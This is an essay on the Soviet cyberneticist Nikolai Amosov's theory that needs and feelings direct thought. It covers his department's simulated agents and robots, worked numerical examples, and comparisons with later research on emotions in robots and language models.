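# Nikolai Amosov on drives, feelings and emotions in artificial reason

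## Who Amosov was and what he claimed about machine minds

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon in Kyiv who also worked in cybernetics, the study of control and information in machines, living things and societies. From the 1960s he argued that needs direct human thought and behaviour, that people experience the state of those needs as pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and that a complete artificial mind would need counterparts of both. He meant this as a plan for working models, and the department of biological cybernetics he led at Kyiv's Institute of Cybernetics built some, first as computer simulations and later as robots.

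Amosov trained as a mechanic and ran shifts at a sawmill's power station in Arkhangelsk before he studied medicine. He completed his medical degree in 1939 and an engineering degree, by correspondence, in 1940 with a design for a large steam-turbine aeroplane. He served through the war as chief surgeon of a field hospital and moved to Kyiv in 1952. Amosov (2002), in *Энциклопедия Амосова. Алгоритм здоровья* (“Amosov's Encyclopedia: The Algorithm of Health”), traces his first hypotheses about the mechanisms of thinking to notebooks he kept as a young surgeon in Cherepovets. His work in cybernetics began in 1958, in a laboratory where his team rehearsed operations with a heart-lung machine he had designed. Engineers and mathematicians joined to study the physiology of the heart, and the Institute of Cybernetics then created a department for the work. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine lists him among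 the founders of the Ukrainian school of biological, medical and psychological cybernetics. At the end of his life, Amosov judged that cybernetics had only satisfied his curiosity, apart from producing some two dozen researchers who took their degrees.

### The reception of the 1965 book

Amosov formulated his hypothesis about the brain in 1964 and published it as a monograph in 1965. The English translation, *Modeling of thinking and the mind*, appeared in New York in 1967. Treating the mind as information processing carried some risk in the Soviet Union. Ivan Pavlov's theory of conditioned reflexes had long been treated as doctrine in physiology, and bookshops still shelved psychology under “The Theory of Marxism-Leninism”.

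That last detail comes from *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, the department's own history, which gives the fullest explanation of why the authorities allowed the book to be published. A debate in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (“Philosophical Issues”), started by the physiologist Bernstein, had just ended in a considerable but incomplete defeat for the traditional Pavlovians. Much became permissible, including doubt about the thesis that higher brain functions are irreducible to lower ones. Many psychologists had meanwhile taken up cybernetic concepts, and some were already describing mental processes as information processing. At worst, officials grumbled about Amosov. According to the history, the authorities would have rejected the book five or ten years earlier.

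Amosov's colleagues supposed that his position also helped the book get published. He was a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, though never a Party member. His memoir gives some support to this idea, since he hoped his seat would protect him from the KGB when he gave public lectures at the edge of what was allowed. But those lectures came a few years after the book, and nobody quotes a censor or editor who let the book pass because of who wrote it. The changed climate probably mattered more. CIA analysts noted in a report on Soviet artificial intelligence research that such work, including brain modelling, was done under the general heading of cybernetics. They also saw that a planned economy might want this work because better machine decisions could serve economic and strategic planning.

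By 1968 Amosov could present the same ideas to a mass readership. The popular-science board of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences approved a brochure that sold for 15 kopecks, in a print run of 20,000. Olena Lupalo, however, quotes him in a biographical essay as complaining in the 1990s that nobody wanted “real intelligence” and that there was therefore no money for it.

### Models, programmes and floors

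Amosov defines his basic terms most clearly in the brochure *Моделирование сложных систем* (“Modeling of Complex Systems”) (Amosov, 1968). He defines a model as a system whose structure and function reflect those of another system, the original. A model always simplifies the original and usually distorts it. Examples include a drawing, an electrocardiogram, and a group of nerve cells that stands for a face. Information is knowledge about a system in the form of a model, so to know something is to have a model of it in the cortex.

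One of Amosov's examples shows how such models build on each other. An animal comes upon a wolf, a sheep and a river, and has to act. It looks at each in turn. The wolf excites a certain pattern of receptors, and links running up from those receptors excite a single model that stands for "wolf". Amosov calls the levels "floors", and each floor holds models of the models beneath it. He illustrates this with receptors *a* to *h*, each of which can be on or off. If *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* are on, they excite two models on the next floor, *A* and *B*, and these excite one model on the floor above, α, which represents the whole pattern.

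The animal has no ready model for this particular scene, so temporary links join "wolf", "sheep" and "river" in the order in which it looked at them. The links last long enough for the animal to add up its reactions to the separate elements and move. If the scene recurs often, the links strengthen and a new model of the whole scene forms at a higher level. After that, the wolf alone may activate the rest. Amosov explained foresight this way. The animal recognizes a familiar sequence from its beginning and acts before the rest arrives, as a reader recognizes a familiar word from its first letters.

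A higher-level model covers more of the world but loses detail. Matching in a living brain is approximate, so many different lower-level patterns can excite the same higher-level model, and nobody could reconstruct the original scene from it. The templates also change with the state of the system, so two brains, or one brain hungry and then fed, will extract different meanings from the same scene. Amosov called this subjectivity, and he thought it applied to machines too, because he considered limitation and subjectivity inherent in extracting information.

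Action runs in the opposite direction, from the top level down. A general model of an act excites more particular ones, and these contract muscles together or in sequence. Here Amosov used the word "programme" for an ordered course of change that a system carries in its structure and that outside influences set off. Reflexes, instincts and duties learned in childhood are all programmes. He added that, in principle, the programme of a complex system can stay the same while other physical processes replace those that carry it out. His discussion of machine minds depends on this claim. Proteins run the programmes of life, but he thought it quite conceivable that artificial systems could run the same programmes of movement, growth and adaptation.

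### Knowing, acting and an inner sphere

Amosov divided every complex system into three interacting parts, which he labelled “knowing”, “actions” and “feelings”. The first perceives the outside world and processes what comes in, and the second acts on that world. The third is the inner sphere, which consists of the system's “body” and the organs that regulate it, and carries the system's own programmes.

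Amosov himself put "feelings" in quotation marks. He believed that the same plan could be found in a cell, an animal, a person and a state, and the word plainly cannot mean the same thing in all of them. RNA and DNA do the regulating in a cell, while the inner sphere of a state consists of the institutions that keep it alive and help it spread. His diagram of a simple animal defines feelings more exactly, as models that regulate the internal organs. He was thus describing a function that tracks how the system's own programmes are faring and influences what the system notices and does next.

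This makes the idea of feelings in a machine less strange than it sounds, because a designer could give a machine models of its own condition and let them influence its choices. Amosov did not ask in the brochure whether such a machine would experience anything, and the three-part scheme works equally well whether or not it would.

The inner sphere matters for knowing as well as acting. Amosov wrote that needs, whether inborn or instilled by upbringing, stimulate a system to find things out, and that feelings express those needs. This happens partly through an amplification and inhibition system, which strengthens the most excited model at each moment and suppresses the others. On this view, a system with only the knowing part could process whatever someone gave it, but nothing inside it would make one question more interesting than another.

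### The claim in his later books

The ambition to model all of this together goes back to the 1965 book. According to the department's history, Amosov chose to model the whole brain of a human being living in society, rather than memory, perception or learning alone. Such a model almost has to include feelings, because how people behave among others depends on fear, affection and duty as well as inference. The book served as a "bible" for several generations of the department's researchers. In *Neural Distributed Representations of Vector Data in Intelligent Information Technologies*, Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and Revunova (2018) still presented the approach of their department, the successor to Amosov's, as a development of his ideas.

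*Искусственный разум* ("Artificial Mind") followed in 1969 and was the first of his books to refer to the machine in its title. The department's historians count it among the works that developed the 1965 hypothesis. In *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks*, Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues (1973) turned the main psychological programmes into networks of concepts and described some experiments with them. Their list of mechanisms includes planning, decision making, forming complex concepts and evaluating situations. Of these, evaluation bears on feelings, because in the 1968 brochure a person decides how to act by comparing the feelings they expect from each option.

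In the 1970s Amosov's emphasis moved from the brain to its algorithm, the procedure that a brain and a machine might share. In *Modeling of intelligence*, Amosov (1974) expected models with the same algorithmic structure as human intelligence in the fairly near future, and thought they would eventually surpass it. The word “algorithm” appears in the titles of his book *Алгоритмы разума* (“Algorithms of the Mind”) and his article *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (1979). The article cites four works, all by Amosov alone or with members of his department. By then the theory drew mostly on the group's own earlier work, which helps explain both its consistency and how little it engaged with rival accounts of motivation.

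The 2002 Encyclopedia extends the scheme to what Amosov called the collective reason of society. Words and signs hold its models, and it has actions of its own. The criteria by which it judges those actions come from biological needs and from ideologies. This is recognisably the scheme of 1968, with criteria in place of “feelings”. The amplification and inhibition system is still in the glossary, next to a “General Algorithm of Reason”. These similarities don't necessarily mean that Amosov held the same views throughout those 34 years. The volume collects earlier popular texts that he edited himself, and he explained in the preface that he had added notes but had not removed what he used to think, even where science had moved on. Part of the continuity therefore comes from his editing.

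### Artificial intellect and the model of personality

Amosov thought a machine could be useful without emotions. In the 1968 brochure he called for an “artificial intellect” that would reproduce the brain's processing of meaning but not its emotional processing. It was to be a heuristic model, in which specialists make informed guesses at quantities that nobody has yet measured. He wanted such a machine because scientific literature was growing very rapidly, and it could take over much of the labour of working through it. He added that it would not yet be a “model of personality” in the full sense, since that would also need programmes of creativity and will.

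The claim about feelings therefore applies only to the more ambitious machine. Another passage in the brochure suggests how the two machines differ. Amosov wrote that a controlling system either receives its goal from outside or creates it, and draws the energy to pursue that goal from its own programmes. The artificial intellect would presumably get its goals from the scientists who used it, while a model of personality would produce at least some of its own.

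He did not keep the terms apart. Ten pages after distinguishing them, he gave some means of controlling emotions as an example of a discovery that no forecast could anticipate. It would make possible an “artificial intellect” on a level with human creative energy. He had just used that name for the machine without emotions, but this machine plainly has them. The underlying idea is still consistent, because creativity depends on emotion in both passages. The later passage also shows that in 1968 he regarded the emotional half of the project as unsolved.

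Amosov came to use the wider sense. The 1974 article refers simply to models of intelligence, and Lupalo reports that by the 1990s he believed in an artificial intelligence “of the highest rank” that would reproduce every function of the human intellect. The word “rank” implies that lesser kinds exist, so the old distinction partly survived as a difference of degree.

It survived more literally in the organisation of the department. Amosov lists the mechanisms of reason and artificial intelligence as one line of research, and psychology and models of personality as another, with separate groups working on each. But the personality models now differed from the one he sketched in 1968. The simplest form of the version in the Encyclopedia is a system of four equations that relate a person's labour to pay and fatigue, and pay and fatigue to how pleasant the person feels. Amosov needed it for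 his simulations of whole societies, and solving it gives how much a citizen will work and earn, and how happy or unhappy they will be.

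## How needs and feelings direct thought and action in his model

A single scene excites many models at once. Seeing a dog, for example, may excite models of its teeth, its legs and the whole animal, as well as its size and speed. Amosov thought sensible action was impossible unless one model prevailed over most of the others, and he used needs and feelings to explain which one prevails.

### From a need to the strongest model

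In the 1968 brochure, Amosov wrote that when the body lacks something, models in the inner sphere become excited, and this excitation is the feeling. Hunger starts this way, which he called "from below". Fear and anger start "from above", when the animal recognises an external threat. These feelings can range in strength from a bare sensation to an emotion.

The feeling then affects perception by passing excitation to the models relevant to the need, which makes them easier to recognise. Strong models suppress weak ones until only one remains, or a few that are compatible. Practice also strengthens models, so familiar objects have an advantage. Amosov wrote that an animal sees everything but mainly recognises whatever worries or interests it most. Matching is approximate, so a feeling can cause mistakes by strengthening a model that fits the scene poorly.

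Amosov proposed that in animals with a cerebral cortex, the amplification and inhibition system (SUT, from its Russian initials) selects the strongest model. He pictured this system as a central station with a branching network. A model can win because the outside stimulus is strong or because a feeling supports it. He called this process attention and considered it the first step of consciousness. The inhibited models keep working in the background, where they gather information about less important matters and can take over if one of those becomes urgent. He used the term "subconscious" only for this background activity, which he did not assign to any part of the brain.

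Amosov later gave up the central station. In the 2002 Encyclopedia, he conceded that nobody could imagine a structure or program that polled millions of models at every moment. His department's simulations could poll all their models only because they contained few. He now suggested that the models compete without central control. An active group of nerve cells inhibits its neighbours, then is inhibited in turn, and another group becomes dominant. Each dominant group is a "thought", and it passes some excitation along its strongest link, which helps determine the next thought.

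### Choosing by expected feeling

When an animal or person recognises something, their model of it is usually linked to several possible actions. In simpler animals, feelings directly determine which action is taken by making it readier to start than the rest. Amosov thought that people add a stage of imagination, in which they can disconnect their models from real stimuli and movement and try out each action mentally before acting.

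A situation first excites the person's own feelings. Some come from instincts and others from programmes that society has instilled, such as duty, and they may call for contradictory actions. The person imagines each action in turn and notes how strongly it would excite a centre for the pleasant and a centre for the unpleasant, which lets hunger, fear and duty be compared on a common measure. The person then does the same from the point of view of other people, usually close ones, whose feelings the brain also models. Imagining their pleasure or distress affects the choice because it evokes a pleasant or unpleasant feeling in the person. The person compares the remembered results and carries out the action expected to bring the most pleasantness and the least unpleasantness. Much of this can happen unconsciously.

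Feelings stay involved during the action. The brain compares what is happening with the plan, using signals from the muscles, the object and the pleasant and unpleasant centres. If the two differ, the person tries harder, changes the plan or stops.

Curiosity arises when a new impression matches nothing in permanent memory, which starts a search programme. The animal first adjusts its senses, for instance by looking more closely, and then acts on the object to get more information. It needn't be aware of any purpose. Meanwhile, some roughly similar model becomes excited and serves as a hypothesis, and the feelings attached to it arise too. Amosov regarded curiosity as the most important stimulus to human knowledge. But he also held that matching is approximate, so almost anything will match something to a degree. Such a machine's curiosity would therefore depend heavily on how close a match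 its designer required.

### A machine with a low battery

Amosov gave no numbers for this procedure in the brochure, so this example uses invented ones on a scale from 0 to 10. A mobile machine's need for energy is 8, because its battery is low, and its need for information is 5. It can see a distant charging point, which gives a weak signal of 2, and a nearby object it doesn't recognise, which gives a signal of 4. The excitation of each model is the signal plus the need that supports it.

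The machine then imagines two actions. Charging would bring pleasure equal to the strength of the energy need, minus 1 for the journey. Inspecting the object would bring a pleasure of 5 for curiosity, plus 2 because the machine predicts, using its model of its owner, that the owner would be pleased. It would also bring displeasure equal to a quarter of the energy need, because the battery might run out.

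| | Energy need at 8 | Energy need at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation of "charging point" | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Excitation of "unfamiliar object" | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Expected balance of charging | 8 − 1 = 7 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Expected balance of inspecting | 5 + 2 − 2 = 5 | 5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.5 |

When its battery is low, the machine notices the charging point first and goes to it. When the battery is fuller, the machine notices the object first and inspects it, although its surroundings and curiosity are the same.

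Attention shifts to the object once the energy need falls below 7, but charging remains the better choice until the need falls below 6.4. Between those values the machine attends to the object first but still decides to charge, so the imagination stage can reverse the priority set by attention.

The example also subtracts the unpleasant from the pleasant, which hides a difficulty. The most pleasant action may also be the most unpleasant, as with a dangerous climb, and the 1968 rule does not determine how much of one outweighs the other. Amosov later summed the two in a single quantity, the "level of mental comfort", which settles the choice once somebody has decided how to weigh each feeling.

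### The General Algorithm of Reason

By 2002 this mechanism had become part of what Amosov called the General Algorithm of Reason. He defined reason as an apparatus that operates on models to control objects according to criteria of what is best. The algorithm works in units called Functional Acts, each with up to eleven steps. He illustrated them with the example of a person meeting a dog.

The person sees an animal, turns to look, perceives it, and recognises a large and probably vicious dog. Next comes the forecast that the dog is running toward them. In the evaluation that follows, fear first makes the person want to run, and the alternative is to shout at the dog. The person checks that they have the strength to run, sets a goal, plans a route, decides, and runs while glancing back. Once the dog has stopped, the person wonders whether they needed to run and remembers the episode for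 next time.

Fear first appears at the fifth step, but feelings supply the energy that carries the act from each step to the next, and the act stops when there is too little of it. Amosov thought that most acts begin from a memory and stop before any movement, and that these unfinished acts make up most of our spontaneous thinking. To explain how people finish what they start, he borrowed the "goal reflex" from Pavlov. This reflex adds energy built up over the steps already completed, and the thought "I must" also helps push the act to completion.

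The steps also repeat unless the balance of feeling is clearly good or clearly bad after a rough first pass. The person looks again, considers other interpretations and plans more carefully until the chance of success is high enough for their tolerance for risk. Two further coefficients reduce the motive to act, one when the object is imaginary and the other when the result is in the future.

Amosov drew a curve for each need, with "payment" along one axis and feeling along the other. Payment is whatever satisfies the need, such as food, possessions, respect or new information. The motive is the difference between the present feeling and the feeling that the expected payment would bring. The curve moves as people adapt. When a need has been satisfied for a long time, they expect more, and the same payment pleases them less.

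### Equations for a personality

The four equations in Amosov's model of personality apply the same idea to work. His summary names only three relations, given here in reconstructed notation. Pay, the stimulus, is a function of labour, *P* = *f*(*L*). Tiredness, the brake, depends on labour and strength of character, *T* = *g*(*L*, *s*). Feeling is then *F* = *h*(*P*) − *k*(*T*). The missing equation may be the condition that fixes *L*, presumably the point at which a little more work would add as much tiredness as pleasure. These relations imply that a stronger person, who tires more slowly, reaches this balance at a higher level of work, with more pay and a better feeling. Amosov reported from his simulations that strong people are always happier, especially under capitalism, but much of that result follows from the model's assumptions.

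The fuller version covers several needs and adds hope and disappointment as feelings that change over time. Amosov based its numbers on a questionnaire he published in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* in June 1990. More than 5,000 people replied, and he treated 500 of them as experts because they were psychologists, doctors, sociologists, philosophers or teachers. They put the ratio of strong to weak character types at three to one, and thought that upbringing could change inborn needs by 25 per cent. They ranked the motives as fear, hunger, sex, property, company, leadership, interest, freedom and play.

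A second list in the same summary runs from pain, fear, hunger and sex through children, property, leadership, freedom, sympathy and interest to convictions. Unlike the first list, it leaves out company and puts interest after freedom. Amosov said that the order varies with a person's character, position and satisfaction, which could explain some of the differences. He also admitted that the subject needed more solid work. The figures reflect what educated newspaper readers believed about motivation, and nobody checked them against behaviour. Amosov himself didn't fit the ranking, since at the end of his life he listed curiosity and creativity as his chief remaining pleasures.

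### Does ranking require feelings?

Amosov argued for building needs and feelings into a machine because a mind works on many competing Functional Acts at once. These differ in importance and duration, so the mind needs a system of priorities to finish the most important one. He also thought that large artificial neural networks could hardly become powerful minds without basic structures, like those beneath the cortex, to contain the criteria and supply the models with activity.

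The first part of the argument is sound for any system that can do only a few things at a time, but it establishes very little about feelings. A computer's operating system can use a fixed order or a timer to decide which waiting program runs next. Amosov's model also allows a choice without feelings, since a loud enough noise can capture attention by itself. Feelings make the ranking follow the system's needs. A machine that has to look after itself in a changing environment needs something like this, because a fixed order would send it to the charging point even when its battery was full.

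If a feeling is only a signal that indicates the state of a need and changes what the system notices and does, a machine built on Amosov's model has feelings. The argument succeeds because this definition is so modest, but it gives no reason to add anything as powerful as human fear or rage. Amosov counted emotion among the causes of bad reasoning and wrote that anger can distort every step of a Functional Act.

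The claim about energy is also open to doubt. In one passage of the Encyclopedia, Amosov named feelings and convictions as the main source of activity in the mind, but in another he gave that role, in the living brain, to the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem. If general arousal can keep models active, feelings may only need to direct the activity.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, addressed a similar problem in his 1967 paper "Motivational and emotional controls of cognition", asking how a system that mostly does one thing at a time could serve several needs in an unpredictable world. His answer included a mechanism that lets an urgent need interrupt whatever the system is doing, and he connected emotion with that interruption. In Amosov's scheme, feelings influence every stage, from recognition to the end of the action. Simon gives emotion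 a narrower role that is easier to defend, because he identifies a specific failure that would occur without it, in which the system would carry on with its task while danger approached. This failure is relevant to Amosov's 1968 diagram of action, where inhibition prevents a switch to another version until the current programme has finished, so a threat would need some way to interrupt it.

Shiller and Petrunya (2021), in *Architectural Approach to Design of Emotional Intelligent Systems*, recount how the British researcher Aaron Sloman and his colleagues later developed Simon's ideas into a design for a whole agent. Shiller and Petrunya want emotions to have a central place in such designs because emotion and cognition are functionally connected. That is good evidence about people and a reason to model emotion if the aim is to imitate them, but it doesn't show that every capable machine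 needs the same connection. Sloman argues more cautiously that some human limitations may be unavoidable consequences of the mechanisms that produce human strengths, in which case designers couldn't keep the strengths and remove the limitations.

Present-day AI counts against the stronger claim. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, though nobody built hunger or fear into them. One could reply that training supplies the evaluations, since rewarding a model for correct proofs makes it favor steps likely to produce them. Amosov left room for this when he wrote that an artificial intellect's specific needs would come from its assigned task.

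The reply defends a role for evaluation, but not for needs in Amosov's sense. Hunger has a current level, which falls after a meal and changes what the animal notices next. A theorem prover's trained preference for valid steps need not weaken after a successful proof. Such a system fits what Amosov called an artificial intellect. Its success shows that much difficult reasoning, including work most people would call creative, can take place without the centres he thought necessary, but it is not evidence about what a full model of personality would require.

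### Emotion concepts in language models

Language models may nevertheless contain something closer to feelings than their training suggests. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations track the emotional tone of the context, and manipulating them changed the model's behaviour. The researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", though they did not claim that it feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares this finding with what emotions do in living things and reaches a mixed conclusion about one of those functions. The representations alter the output, but they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as biological emotions do.

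Amosov expected feelings to have largely these effects. His model also suggests testing whether an emotion concept signals the state of a need. A person can have a model of fear, and recognise fear in a novel, without being afraid. Amosov places the concept in the knowing part of the mind and the feeling in the inner sphere. The Anthropic experiment shows that emotion concepts influence what Claude writes, but more evidence would be needed to show that any of them signals the state of a need that Claude has.

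*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a closely related objection. Human writing contains rich relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model that learns to predict such writing may pick them up without acquiring emotions of its own. Steering the model through these concepts doesn't rule this out, because the model already uses them to predict text. Better evidence would be an internal structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text could not fully explain. The energy signal in the earlier example meets the first part of that standard in a very simple way, since it tracks the machine's own battery.

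Passing would still not show that a system felt anything, since an internal signal can guide behaviour without any experience. David Dubrovsky (2021), a Russian philosopher of mind, discusses this in *The task of creating an Artificial General Intelligence and the problem of consciousness*. He quotes a Russian book on general AI whose authors expect such a system to have varied motivation, with analogues of curiosity and surprise, but see no need to give it every human emotion or experiences like ours. Dubrovsky accepts that designers could in theory reproduce the functions of conscious states without the experience. He objects that the book's analogues are too abstract to build from, and wants researchers first to describe exactly what each conscious state does.

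## What his department built: simulated agents and robots

In his 1968 brochure, Amosov discussed how to build “working” models of complex systems on computers. His department later simulated agents whose feelings influenced their choices. It also built a family of robots, but there is little sign that the robots had feelings of any kind.

### How an M-network works

An M-network is a set of linked nodes, each standing for something a person could name, such as a wolf, fear or running away. Each node has a level of excitation, which it passes along its links to strengthen or inhibit other nodes. A researcher can therefore see from the network what the simulated agent, called an M-automaton, is attending to and how afraid it is.

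A program can run such a network in small steps of time. The following rule illustrates the idea and is not the department's own formula:

*e*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *r* · *e*ᵢ(*t*) + *s*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · *e*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *e*ᵢ is the excitation of node *i*, *r* is the share of it retained from the previous step, and *s*ᵢ is any signal from the senses. The last term sums the input from other nodes, where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from node *j* and is negative if the link inhibits. After each update, the SUT raises the excitation of the most excited node and lowers that of its competitors.

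Feelings are ordinary nodes in this sum. Hunger, for example, is a node with a positive link to "food". The pleasant and unpleasant centres can be nodes too.

The example of the machine with a low battery shows what the SUT adds. The charging point scored 10 and the unfamiliar object 9. Suppose that their nodes receive these amounts at every step, that each node keeps half its excitation from one step to the next, and that the SUT then adds 2 to the stronger node and takes 2 from the other. After the first step the nodes stand at 12 and 7. At the second step they reach 16 and 12.5 before the SUT acts again, so the charging point's lead has grown from 1 to 3.5.

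The charging point now keeps the machine's attention even as the battery fills. If the energy need falls slowly, attention shifts to the object only when the need drops below 5, instead of at 7, as it would without the SUT. Likewise, a machine already occupied with the object doesn't shift its attention to the charging point until its energy need rises above 9.

A stronger SUT makes the machine more persistent but less attentive. Between 5 and 9, the machine stays with whatever it noticed first, so a slight change in the battery reading doesn't make it turn back and forth. But the same setting lets its battery run further down before it notices the charger.

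### The 1973 simulation

In 1973, Amosov, Kasatkin, Kasatkina and Talaev published a book on their simulations, *Automata and Intelligent Behavior: Experience in Simulation*, which Amosov still cited in his 1979 article on the algorithm of intellect. Amosov and colleagues also published a paper on semantic networks in 1973. Its authors included Ernst Kussul and V. D. Fomenko, who also worked on the department's first robot.

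An obvious test of the theory would be to run such an agent with its feelings switched off. This is easy in an M-network, because each feeling has its own node that a researcher can hold at zero. The department's history, *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, does not mention such a run or describe the agent's environment, network size or performance. Amosov later remarked that the simulations contained few models, which suggests that the networks were small.

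Even if an agent failed badly without feelings, the failure would be hard to interpret. If the designers relied on hunger to excite the node for food, an agent without hunger would ignore food, but this would only confirm that they had built it that way. A fairer comparison would give the same tasks to a second agent designed from the start to work without feelings, perhaps with a fixed list of priorities. The tasks would also have to vary, because the list might do just as well in a small, predictable environment. Feelings should help mainly when the agent's own condition changes in ways its designers did not foresee.

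### Kussul and TAIR

Kussul initiated and supervised the work on robots. He had taken his doctorate in neural networks at the Institute of Cybernetics in 1967 and later succeeded Amosov as head of the department. Amosov at first objected strongly to what he regarded as a digression into hardware, and his colleagues had to reassure him. The history gives no reason for his objection. A possible one is that a self-driving cart needs very little of the mind Amosov wanted to model, that of a person living in society.

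The department built its first robot, TAIR (Transport Automatic Integral Robot), between 1972 and 1975. According to the department's history, it was the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union. TAIR was a powered three-wheeled cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its controller was a neural network built as an electronic circuit, in which each node was a small transistor circuit and each link was a resistor.

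In a circuit of this kind, a lower resistance lets more current through and so acts as a stronger link. Currents from several links add up where they meet, so the circuit can do the kind of addition in the rule above without a digital computer. But an ordinary resistor has a fixed value. Unless the designers add something adjustable, the robot cannot strengthen a link through practice the way Amosov thought a brain does.

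The researchers tested TAIR in the park near Amosov's heart surgery clinic, where the department had its premises. They gave it the coordinates of a point, which it had to reach without hitting people, trees or benches. The historians conclude that a hardware network could in principle control a fully autonomous robot. They also say that the trials showed how complicated it is to organise a robot's interaction with a natural environment, and that such a robot would need a network it could train. They give no count of successful trips or collisions, so TAIR's reliability is hard to judge.

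The team showed a short film of TAIR at the Fourth International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi in 1975. In *Transport Robot with Network Control System*, Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko (1975) described the network's input data and general structure and set out a programme for refining it. The three names are in Russian alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate who did most of the work.

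The department presented its semantic networks in a separate paper, *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independent Control* (Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina, 1975), printed just before the one on TAIR. Only Amosov signed both. Kasatkin and Kasatkina, who had co-written the 1973 simulation book, therefore continued with networks of concepts, while Kussul and Fomenko worked on the cart.

Neither the department's history nor the abstract of the conference paper mentions nodes in TAIR's network for feelings, needs or other internal states. People chose the destination and the sensors detected obstacles, so TAIR could do everything the historians describe without keeping track of its own condition.

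It would stretch Amosov's definition too far to call the rangefinder's signal a simple kind of fear because it made the robot turn away from things that might damage it. In his definition a feeling indicates the state of a need, but the rangefinder only measured the distance to a bench. A signal that grew stronger as the battery ran down, and made TAIR turn back before reaching its destination, would have been much closer to what he meant.

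### Learning and later robots

In 1979, following up the main lesson of the park trials, the department built MALYSH to study whether robots with neural networks could be taught. The historians don't say what MALYSH learned. Kussul continued to work on robots and networks, and *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network* (Gol'tsev and Kussul', 1982) applied the approach to describing the robot itself.

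The next two robots had more practical purposes. The researchers used STAR, built in 1980–1981, to develop control algorithms for a much larger transport robot based on a commercial truck loader. MAVR followed in 1984–1986. The Soviet Ministry of Defence ordered the research because it wanted an autonomous robot that could cross rough ground. MAVR's barrel-shaped wheels housed and protected its control circuits, and it had optical sensors, a rangefinder and touch sensors. A neural network on its on-board computer chose its direction and other actions.

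The history mentions no needs or feelings in any of these machines. The circumstances in which they were built may explain this as well as any technical difficulty. In the 1980s the Communist Party and the government gave direct instructions to pursue robotics, which created a niche for artificial intelligence researchers. A customer who orders a transport robot wants it to go where it is sent, and needs or feelings that could interfere with that would make it a worse product. Soviet industry could not make effective use of such advanced devices, and the boom gradually ended.

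Evaluation returned to the department's work in the 1980s, when its researchers developed VESTA, a software system that helped experts turn their vague judgements into a neural network to support decisions. The evaluations were the expert's, so VESTA was closer to the artificial intellect of 1968 than to a model of personality.

Gritsenko and colleagues review the department's later work on networks with distributed representations, in which a pattern across many nodes stands for each item. A feeling represented this way would no longer have a single node that a researcher could hold at zero.

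### A robot with explicit emotions

More than thirty years after TAIR, the Moscow researcher V. E. Karpov built a small robot that did have needs and emotions, and ran it with and without emotional feedback. He wanted emotions that changed what the robot did. In *Эмоции роботов* ("Emotions of Robots"), he complains that roboticists mostly imitate the outward signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, to make machines more comfortable to deal with.

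The robot moved around in a walled area with obstacles. Green patches around the obstacles counted as food. Dark patches counted as danger, and so did being close to an obstacle. The robot grew hungrier with time and could eat only on a green patch, so it had to approach the obstacles it otherwise avoided. It had a rangefinder and a colour sensor, and a computer controlled it over Bluetooth.

Karpov took his theory from the physiologist Pavel Simonov, who held that an emotion reflects a need and the estimated chance of satisfying it. In the first version of the program, each action has a readiness *a*, which for eating is the smaller of two numbers, the need for food and the signal that food is present. The robot carries out only the action with the highest readiness. The emotion attached to each action is then

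*E*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ · (*f*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)

where *N*ᵢ is the need that the action serves, and *f*ᵢ is 1 for the action the robot carries out and 0 for the others. The sum over all actions is the robot's overall emotional state.

Suppose the needs for food and safety are both at their maximum of 1, the food signal is 0.45 and the wall signal is 0.65. The robot flees. The emotion for fleeing is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 and the emotion for eating is −0.45, so if these are the only two actions, the total is −0.10. Oddly, the positive emotion for carrying out an action shrinks as the reason for it grows stronger. With a wall signal of 1, fleeing would add nothing to the total, which mainly measures what the robot leaves undone.

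In the second version, Karpov fed these emotions back into a network of simplified neurons. While the robot flees, the negative emotion for eating grows and strengthens the effect of the food signal. Eventually the robot starts to eat, the negative emotion for fleeing grows, and the robot runs away again. With the needs and signals just given, the robot kept alternating between eating and fleeing, and weaker feedback made it switch more often. Amosov's SUT instead strengthens the model that is already strongest.

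The feedback helped more when the sensors were noisy. Karpov put the robot in front of a weak wall signal and a moderately strong dark patch, where it could flee or wander. Karpov varied the noise and the strength of the feedback, then kept the noise constant in a second run.

| Run | Sensor noise | Emotional feedback | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0 | Steady fleeing |
| First | 0.2 | 0 | Alternates between fleeing and wandering |
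| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | Steady fleeing |
| Second | Constant | 0 | Alternates |
| Second | Constant | 0.05 | Steady |
| Second | Constant | 0.7 | Alternates |

The theory needed this kind of comparison, and the results partly support emotional feedback. In these runs, a moderate amount of feedback let the robot stick to one action despite unreliable sensors, but too much brought the problem back. Karpov didn't compare the feedback with simpler remedies that might have worked equally well, such as averaging several sensor readings or making the robot continue each action for a minimum time.

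Setting the feedback to zero also left the robot's needs in place, so hunger could still affect what it did, which is enough to make it a feeling in Amosov's sense. The comparison therefore tested what emotion added to a robot that already had feelings. The robot also did not imagine the results of its actions and compare how pleasant they would be, a process central to Amosov's account of human choice.

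In another run, the wall signal dropped to zero while the robot was alternating between eating and fleeing. With the feedback still on, it kept alternating for a while, as if the wall were still there. Karpov called these phantom signals and regarded them as an example of emotion making up for missing information. That could help a robot whose rangefinder briefly fails to detect a real wall, but here the robot was interrupting its meal to flee when there was no wall.

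## What a machine with drives would pursue

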